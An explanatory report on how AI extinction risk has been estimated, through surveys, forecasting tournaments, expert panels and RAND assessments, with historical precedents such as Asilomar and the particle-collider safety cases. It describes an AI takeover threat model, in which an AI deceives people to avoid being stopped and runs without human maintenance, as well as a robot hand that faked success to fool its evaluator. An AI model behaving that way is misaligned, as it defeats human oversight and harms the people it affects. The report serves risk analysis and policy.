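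Nine in ten researchers invited in 2024 did not reply, and nobody knows whether they were less worried than those who did or just busy. Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to draw up its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could bias the extinction figure in either direction, because a person who expects AI to be very powerful may be more hopeful or more afraid. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, and answers the main criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

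*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of respondents matters. People who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to almost the same question. Their version specified that AI development was "unimpeded", and they answered it more than two years later, so the choice of respondents does not account for the whole difference. But a campaigner could quote either survey and truthfully say that people who follow the subject gave that answer.

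Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with high estimates of the probability of extinction, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes this year.

### A tournament that changed few minds

Surveys record first impressions. To get more considered answers, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked through four stages, read one another's reasons and could earn money by persuading others.

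The AI experts' final median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them were at or below 1%. Multiplying the value of everyone's lives by the experts' median gives an expected loss about eight times as large as using the superforecasters' median. According to the institute's report on the tournament, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

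The Forecasting Research Institute then studied why the two sides disagreed, and traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. In its later *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. More evidence about how AI models work would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how governments would respond.

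Some forecasters' estimates of extinction risk are low partly because they expect governments to act. A legislature that did nothing because of such an estimate would undermine one of the assumptions behind it.

The same 2026 work shows how much a condition can change the result. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked its standing panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate for the chance of this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if progress was rapid and AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A newspaper could accurately report either figure, but an overall estimate also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who accepted both figures, thought these were the only two possibilities and gave rapid progress a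 one in four chance would arrive at 4%.

The institute has itself had trouble describing such answers. It asked the panel's members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures differ because someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

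### The panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and estimated the probability of different levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When the panel assumed that governments and companies took practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%.

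These figures look far more alarming than the tournament's, but the panel was judging a much smaller event. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those thresholds are a tenth of the deaths and a hundredth of the losses in the definition of a global catastrophe that Willis and colleagues cite. A very expensive computer failure that killed nobody would count. The scale also covered harms to society, such as permanent authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. Two experts who both answered 20% may therefore have been thinking of very different disasters.

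The 95% confidence interval around the panel's average of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It describes uncertainty in that average and does not mean that the true risk probably lies in that range. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not real-world frequencies.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 18 risks, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe but ignore this overlap. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, comments that risks of this size would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. His comparison fairly reflects how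 worried the panel is, but it is less fair as a comparison of risks, since aviation regulators have crashes and component failures to count.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers recruited people who already worked on AI or its governance. They invited 826 experts through the two channels they could track, and 163 completed the survey. People who study AI harms for a living may well rate them higher than others would. The comparison between the two scenarios is probably more useful to a legislator than any single percentage, because it at least shows where the panel thought precautions would help.

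### Personal estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Some news coverage omitted or changed the time frame. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), left it out. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported it correctly in the article, but the summary at the top said "this decade", which would make the deadline several years earlier.

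By then several other figures of about 10% were in circulation, and they measured different things.

| Who gave the figure | What would have to happen | By when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median of 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years | 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Median of 10% |
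| The Delphi panel, on 18 of 24 risks | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for each |
| Hubinger | Every human dies | Within ten years | More than 10% |

Hubinger's claim is by far the strongest of these. Other personal estimates are hard to place in the table. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports, in a summary that gives no date, that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction and called that "ridiculously high". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. That could include extinction, but also a dictatorship or an economic collapse, so his figure is not a probability of extinction.

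Hubinger and Nanda know a lot about the systems they work on, and a court or committee might reasonably want to hear what they have seen. But neither percentage comes with a calculation that an outsider could check. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, calls such predictions "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, though he also wants governments to regulate AI.

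The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control was before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the probability between 60% and 80%, while others thought the risk was low. A third group said that people know far too little to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

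### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for refusing to estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue first that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them reasons, and that a probability doesn't count as a reason until somebody explains where it came from. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

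Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning that they rely on past cases. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at similar drivers, the "reference class". Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to estimate. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, and a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things we do not know.

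An estimate can also be deduced from a theory, if the theory is good enough to calculate from. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size rises, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and estimate from that when it might be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it does not address whether people would lose control of the AI.

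This leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the 2022 tournament as the best exercise of its kind and use it as their main evidence. Its participants had months to think and argue, yet the estimates of an AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differed by a factor of at least 100. The participants' written reasons contained stories about how AI might or might not kill everyone, but no quantitative models to support them.

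Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions, such as those about politics, gives almost no reason to trust a forecaster on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, we would need on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard formula that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard formula.

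They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to aim high, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover the loss. Once a tournament publishes its median, later forecasters may start from that number. AI models seem to do something similar. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among the researchers. At least 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so an official who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may get an answer based on the same surveys.

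Narayanan and Kapoor would accept forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. On extinction, they want governments to ignore probability estimates, reject restrictions on AI development, and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

### Can governments do without a number?

One reply is that a government cannot avoid the judgement by refusing to write it down, because letting companies continue treats the risk as low enough to accept. A reader who commented on the essay made the related point that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a claim about likelihood, with no better record behind it. They answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the estimate.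 But this is a rule about the burden of proof, and someone can accept everything they say about forecasting and still put that burden on the companies. The fact that governments have to make a judgement doesn't make the published figures more reliable, either. A decision to let companies continue shows only that the government considers the risk tolerable, and it could do so at 3% or at 0.38%.

Governments also rely on expert judgement in other fields where they have little data. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy asked a panel of earth scientists how likely a volcano was to erupt through the nuclear-waste store it planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. This shows that an official body can use experts' probability estimates responsibly. But the earth scientists could date old lava flows nearby, and AI researchers have no equivalent evidence. A judge deciding whether an estimate was reliably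 derived would probably consider that difference.

The thought experiment about the two forecasters is weaker than its enormous numbers make it seem. The forecasters answer different questions, hardly any of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart under either scoring rule. Researchers could run such a test, but it would not show that skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures carries over to extinction by AI. The lack of a reference class therefore remains the more serious objection.

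Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions. Four of the 38 concerned AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
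| Actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four surprises in the same direction suggest that both groups expected AI to improve too slowly, although events with a 10% chance do happen. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that if we trust either group on extinction, it should be the superforecasters, because trained forecasters usually beat specialists. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the short-run questions, and the specialists did better on AI.

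The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and views about long-term risk, so its results do not support the conclusion that the superforecasters' 0.38% is also too low. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, although the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than they were individually.

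More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

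## What have government-commissioned and think-tank assessments found?

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send congressional committees expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and extinction over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The law requires estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but makes no such exception for the total.

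The secretary must also list very unlikely threats, explain the assessment's limits, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The Act also requires federal emergency plans to include a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, even if several layers of critical infrastructure are out of action for a long time. Such a strategy makes sense for a pandemic or a nuclear war, but it can only help if there are survivors. Although the Act covers extinction, it asks officials to plan mostly for disasters that people survive.

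The first report was due by 23 December 2023. The department asked RAND, which runs a federally funded research centre for it, to do the assessment. RAND announced it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), about ten months after the deadline. The assessment is only semi-official, because its findings do not necessarily represent the department's opinion.

### Six hazards without a common number

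Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, they assessed how it could cause harm, how bad and how likely the harm would be, how good the evidence is, and what anyone could do about it. The harms they counted were deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as control over one's surroundings. This last harm could occur without any deaths, for example if AI systems took over most decisions.

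In the assessment Congress requested, the researchers chose not to make probabilities their main result. They thought there was too little evidence on very new risks such as AI, and that even a structured survey of experts would probably fall short. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. Their list of tasks does not include the combined 30-year estimate that Congress wanted.

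| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroid or comet | Impact with global effects about once in 10 million years | Craters and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
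| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcano | Supereruption about once in 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record | Constant |

Even the firmest figures in this table are not probabilities of extinction. One supereruption every 15,000 years means about a 0.2% chance over the 30 years Congress asked about, but humans have survived at least two, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago and at Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. To estimate the chance that an eruption would cause extinction, we would need to know how societies collapse and whether they recover. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in current understanding of how a catastrophe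 might lead to collapse or extinction. They stress that low confidence is not the same as low probability, and means that the current view could easily change.

The assessment concludes that global catastrophic risk as a whole is rising, mainly because of human activity, but it is inconsistent about AI. Its table of trends marks the risk from AI as "increasing", but according to the accompanying text, the uncertainties make it hard to determine any change with confidence. This may mean that the direction of the change is fairly clear but its size is not. Quoting only the table makes the finding sound firmer than it is.

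### AI in the 2024 assessment

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. An asteroid or a virus does physical damage directly, but AI can do so only through people, weapons or infrastructure. Someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, or an AI system that controls something important might do what its designers rewarded instead of what they wanted.

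They illustrate the second problem with a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained a robot hand to pick up a ball. A person watched through a camera and rewarded the hand when it seemed to succeed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The mistake was harmless, but a similar failure could matter a great deal if an AI system advising a military commander wrongly reported that enemy missiles were on their way. A government might also start a nuclear war because it overestimated an AI system's ability to find and destroy the other side's weapons.

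An automated error can grow quickly without superintelligence. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day. The obstacles to pandemics and chemical weapons are more physical, because somebody still has to make any dangerous molecule that an AI system suggests. Willis and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to suggest that AI's effects on existing dangers would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they studied. AI could also reduce some of these dangers, for instance by helping people detect an outbreak or an asteroid.

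They are more dismissive of the idea that AI could take power from humanity altogether. They call its likelihood over a century "unknowable", but say there is "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They ask how a highly capable system that had escaped control would cause a catastrophe, and find that the existing answers are only thought exercises.

That is a reasonable complaint, because descriptions of a takeover tend to be vague at this point. The 30-year statement is less convincing. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether apparent jumps in language models' abilities are real. A machine would not need to be conscious to take control, and it could become dangerous without any sudden jump. A lack of compelling evidence that something could happen is also different from evidence that it could not. Willis and colleagues wrote before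 the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, so they could not consider what those showed about containment.

For each hazard, the assessment covers ways to prevent it, interrupt it, reduce its effects and recover afterwards. For AI, the possible measures include human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The assessment lists the pause as an option without recommending it. It marks recovery "not applicable" because nobody can plan to recover from a catastrophe whose form is unknown. Emergency planning is much of the Act's purpose, so this omission leaves out part of what the Act asked for.

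Their general advice is to develop plans where the evidence is adequate, fund research where it is poor, and keep plans flexible where research cannot remove the uncertainty. For AI, that means more research and flexible plans. They do not conclude that the risk is too small to address, although officials could easily misread "deeply uncertain" that way.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

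*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines whether AI could cause human extinction, a question the earlier assessment had left open. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", and then tried to disprove this.

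A RAND team assessed whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the exercise a set of war games and simulations. Vermeer describes something closer to an engineering review, in which the team worked out what each method of killing everyone would require and looked for the point at which it would fail.

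The hypothesis is easier to refute than to prove, because one convincing scenario would refute it, while even after three scenarios had failed, a fourth might succeed. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that the team could neither confirm nor rule out would not count against it.

**Nuclear weapons.** The team considered three ways in which AI could lead to a nuclear launch. A government might give an AI system a role in the decision, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it might break into the control systems. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. Even if an AI chose the targets that would burn best, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor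 that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

RAND's two studies are hard to reconcile on the risk of human extinction from nuclear war. Willis and colleagues wrote that the ecological damage from such a war could result in extinction. The second team, writing seven months later, did more to test the claim, but Vermeer says only that the war would "most likely" fall short of extinction. Neither study rules it out.

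A disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get the population below 5,000, a pandemic would have to leave alive no more than about one person in 1.6 million. To cause extinction this way, an AI would have to acquire or design the pathogens, produce them, turn them into weapons and release them around the world. It would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, after the power stations and data centres it depended on had lost their staff.

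The Sociable quotes the team's conclusion that they could not determine whether pandemics were a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer's article for the general public goes further, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected. The two statements would carry different weight as evidence before a court or a committee.

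**Greenhouse gases.** The team concluded that AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since some people could survive near the poles. But factories can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would make the planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Someone would have to make the gases on an enormous scale and hide both the purpose of the production and its emissions from international monitors.

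Oddly for a study of AI, the role of AI is least clear in the scenario whose physics is best established. That scenario gives governments a reason to monitor the gases involved, whether or not they are worried about AI.

The scenarios could also occur together. A pathogen could be somewhat less lethal and still cause extinction if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a group large enough to recover might still die out. The Sociable quotes the team on both points, which weaken the reassuring finding about nuclear weapons because it addresses whether anyone would survive the war more than what would happen to the survivors over the following centuries.

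### What an AI would need

The team drew four requirements from the three scenarios. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer argues that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, since developers are trying to make systems more autonomous and have already observed some capacity for scheming and deception in them.

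The requirement of an extinction objective probably doesn't exclude much of the argument that a machine could kill people simply because they were in its way. A system with a different goal could still adopt extinction as a step towards it, if it judged that any surviving humans might switch it off. The requirement does exclude accidents, and Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

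These requirements are more useful to a regulator than a percentage would be, because researchers can check for some of them, such as whether a model deceives its overseers. Officials can also find out which laboratories and factories let AI systems operate equipment without human approval. It would be harder to establish that a system had no dangerous objective, because nobody can yet identify one by examining the system's internal workings. The best place to intervene may therefore be the physical systems. Robots that could run power stations and repair data centres without people would be easy to notice, and Vermeer's team considers them necessary for the last stage of every plan.

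A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response posted the following month, argues that killing everyone would become much easier once people had lost control to an AI. An AI that governed a population could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. It also would not need to act quickly, because nobody could take power back from it.

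This is a good objection to the parts of the analysis that depend on secrecy and speed. An AI in permanent control would not have to hide its chemical plants from inspectors, and it could spend decades building robots before it harmed anyone. But the objection assumes the AI already has that control, so the difficulty becomes whether a machine could gain it over every country, which Vermeer's team did not set out to answer. Past genocides are cited in the reply as proof that killing a controlled population is easy, but their human perpetrators did not depend on their victims for their own survival.

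### What a scenario can prove

Scenario analysis describes step by step how an event could unfold and examines each step. Climate researchers sometimes call the result a "storyline". Willis and colleagues favour it when there is too little evidence for a full calculation, because it separates the well-understood steps from the guesses and shows where somebody could intervene. A government can also use a scenario to test whether a plan would still work if events went that way.

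The pathogen scenario illustrates these advantages. We know a good deal about how diseases spread, much less about whether an AI could run a laboratory unaided, and almost nothing about whether it would hunt down the last survivors. Better pandemic surveillance would help against the early stages of the scenario even if the last one is unrealistic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly treats certain capabilities as precursors to risks, so that developers and regulators can look for them before harm occurs.

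A scenario can show that an outcome is physically possible, as with the greenhouse gases, or that one particular method would fail, as with the warheads, but it can't show how probable an outcome is. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as described, because more things have to happen. Readers can easily assume that the detail makes it more likely. Willis and colleagues count it as an advantage that people naturally think about risks as events, but this habit can also make a well-told disaster seem more probable than it is.

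The method is no better at proving safety. Vermeer's team examined three known dangers, so their results do not address Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a superintelligence might use a means nobody has thought of. The study also does not cover the gradual transfer of decisions to AI, because everyone might survive it.

Vermeer concludes that governments should not shut AI down, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He may be right, but this is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and the three scenarios don't establish it. His more modest advice to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research does follow directly from them. Each of these measures would be worth considering even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

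### Expert panels and the evidence dilemma

Think tanks also publish assessments that depend more heavily on the current state of AI, and these can go out of date within months. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, written in 2025, based its scepticism partly on the observation that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023. It cited OpenAI's disappointing GPT-4.5, which made up answers about 37% of the time. The leading models have improved a great deal since then, so that part of the argument no longer holds. Brookings also reported that many researchers doubted whether predicting the next word could ever lead to human-level general intelligence. Better models have not settled that question, though a system could be dangerous without such intelligence.

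The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) draws on a June 2025 roundtable about risks at the intersection of AI and biology. The federation held it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in training powerful AI models, and invited experts from universities, companies and government. A roundtable can quickly gather policy options from people with different expertise, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk because the organisers choose the participants and summaries tend to understate disagreement.

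The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published that February. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 independent experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The experts summarised existing research and did not recommend particular policies. They judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. They disagreed about how likely such a loss of control was. Some considered it implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe.

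The experts considered an equally wide range of possibilities for AI progress through 2030. Progress might slow if developers ran short of data or energy, continue at about the same rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems took over more AI research. The experts' views would not support a government's decision to plan for only one of these possibilities.

The British government's 2023 National Risk Register listed AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-running problem that gradually wears down the economy, society or national security. It rated emergencies such as floods and pandemics by likelihood and impact, but did not rate AI this way. This avoids inventing a number for an uncertain risk, but makes AI harder to compare with the emergencies that compete for the same money. The chronic category also suits a gradual loss of influence better than a sudden loss of control.

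Bengio and his colleagues describe the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before the rules do. Regulators of medicines and chemicals face a similar dilemma, but they can learn from the first injuries. No regulator could learn from an extinction, so a government that waits for evidence has to look for evidence of the earlier steps, such as deception, escape from a developer's control or the ability to operate without people. It could reasonably say in advance which of these findings would make it act, because otherwise it could treat each new finding as another reason to wait.

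## What did courts and regulators do with earlier claims that a technology could destroy the world?

No court or regulator considered whether an atomic bomb could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, because the bomb project was secret. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues planning the bomb that its heat might make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon found reasons to think this could not happen. Teller and two co-authors later set out the calculation in a secret report for the Los Alamos laboratory, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, but still thought further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had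 little experimental support.

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but Los Alamos later badly underestimated the power of a bomb. In 1954 its designers expected the Castle Bravo device to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers made this mistake in a hard science, knowing that the stakes were high.

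### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using strains too weak to survive outside. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976.

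Asilomar shows that scientists can restrict their own research before anyone has been hurt. But it was an easier case than a risk of extinction, because the main fear was disease, and researchers could test the weakened strains and relax the rules as they learned more.

The courts became involved when scientists wanted to release altered bacteria on purpose. Researchers at the University of California had removed a gene that helps a common bacterium form ice on leaves, and they planned to spray the modified bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost. The NIH approved the experiment, and an activist group sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them.

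In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order stopping the experiment until the NIH properly assessed it. The agency had barely discussed whether the bacteria would drift beyond the field and what they might do elsewhere. The judges did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous, and they lifted a broader order that had kept the NIH from approving other releases. Researchers carried out the experiment on potatoes in 1987, without apparent harm.

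A judge needs no training in microbiology to notice that an agency has skipped an obvious question. But this kind of review can only delay a project, because the agency may study the danger properly and then accept it. The review also requires an agency that is responsible for the project, and that requirement was the difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider.

### The feared collider accidents

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the collider to smash particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Critics thought the collisions might produce one of several things physicists had described in theory but never seen.

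One feared outcome was a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and swallow it. Another was a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were stable and had the wrong electric charge, they might convert every nucleus they touched into more strange matter. If the vacuum of space is not in its lowest energy state, the collisions might also disturb it and start a bubble of destruction that expanded at the speed of light. The plaintiffs in Hawaii added magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which they thought could start a runaway reaction.

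The main reply to all these fears is that similar collisions already happen in nature, and the Earth has survived them. Particles from space, called cosmic rays, constantly hit the Earth and the stars, often at much higher energies than colliders reach. According to a German brochure hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), it would take about a million Large Hadron Colliders to match the number of collisions that cosmic rays have caused on Earth over several billion years.

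This argument has a gap because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it produces moves fast and may pass straight through the planet. Two beams that collide head-on can produce something slow enough to stay. To address this, physicists who assessed an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make in open space and how many would later end up in stars. Stars explode too rarely to fit the dangerous version of the theory, so the physicists put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

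Five years after that collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another gap in the argument that it was safe. Our planet's survival is weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because nobody would be alive to notice in the places where one had happened. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. They found no hidden danger, but the collider had already been running for years on a flawed safety argument.

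Johnson describes how the argument that colliders would not cause a black-hole disaster also changed. In 1999, physicists thought that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. In 2001, theorists showed that the new collider might make one if space had extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that small black holes evaporate. The next year William Unruh, a respected authority on the theory, questioned it.

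CERN's 2008 report drew on a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano whose safety argument does not depend only on black holes evaporating. They argued that several physical theories predict that any black holes the collider produced would decay rapidly. If the black holes lasted, they would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that became trapped in the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the planet's natural lifetime or grow fast enough to have destroyed certain very dense stars that astronomers can still see. CERN's reviewers found no basis for concern.

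### Two American rulings on different grounds

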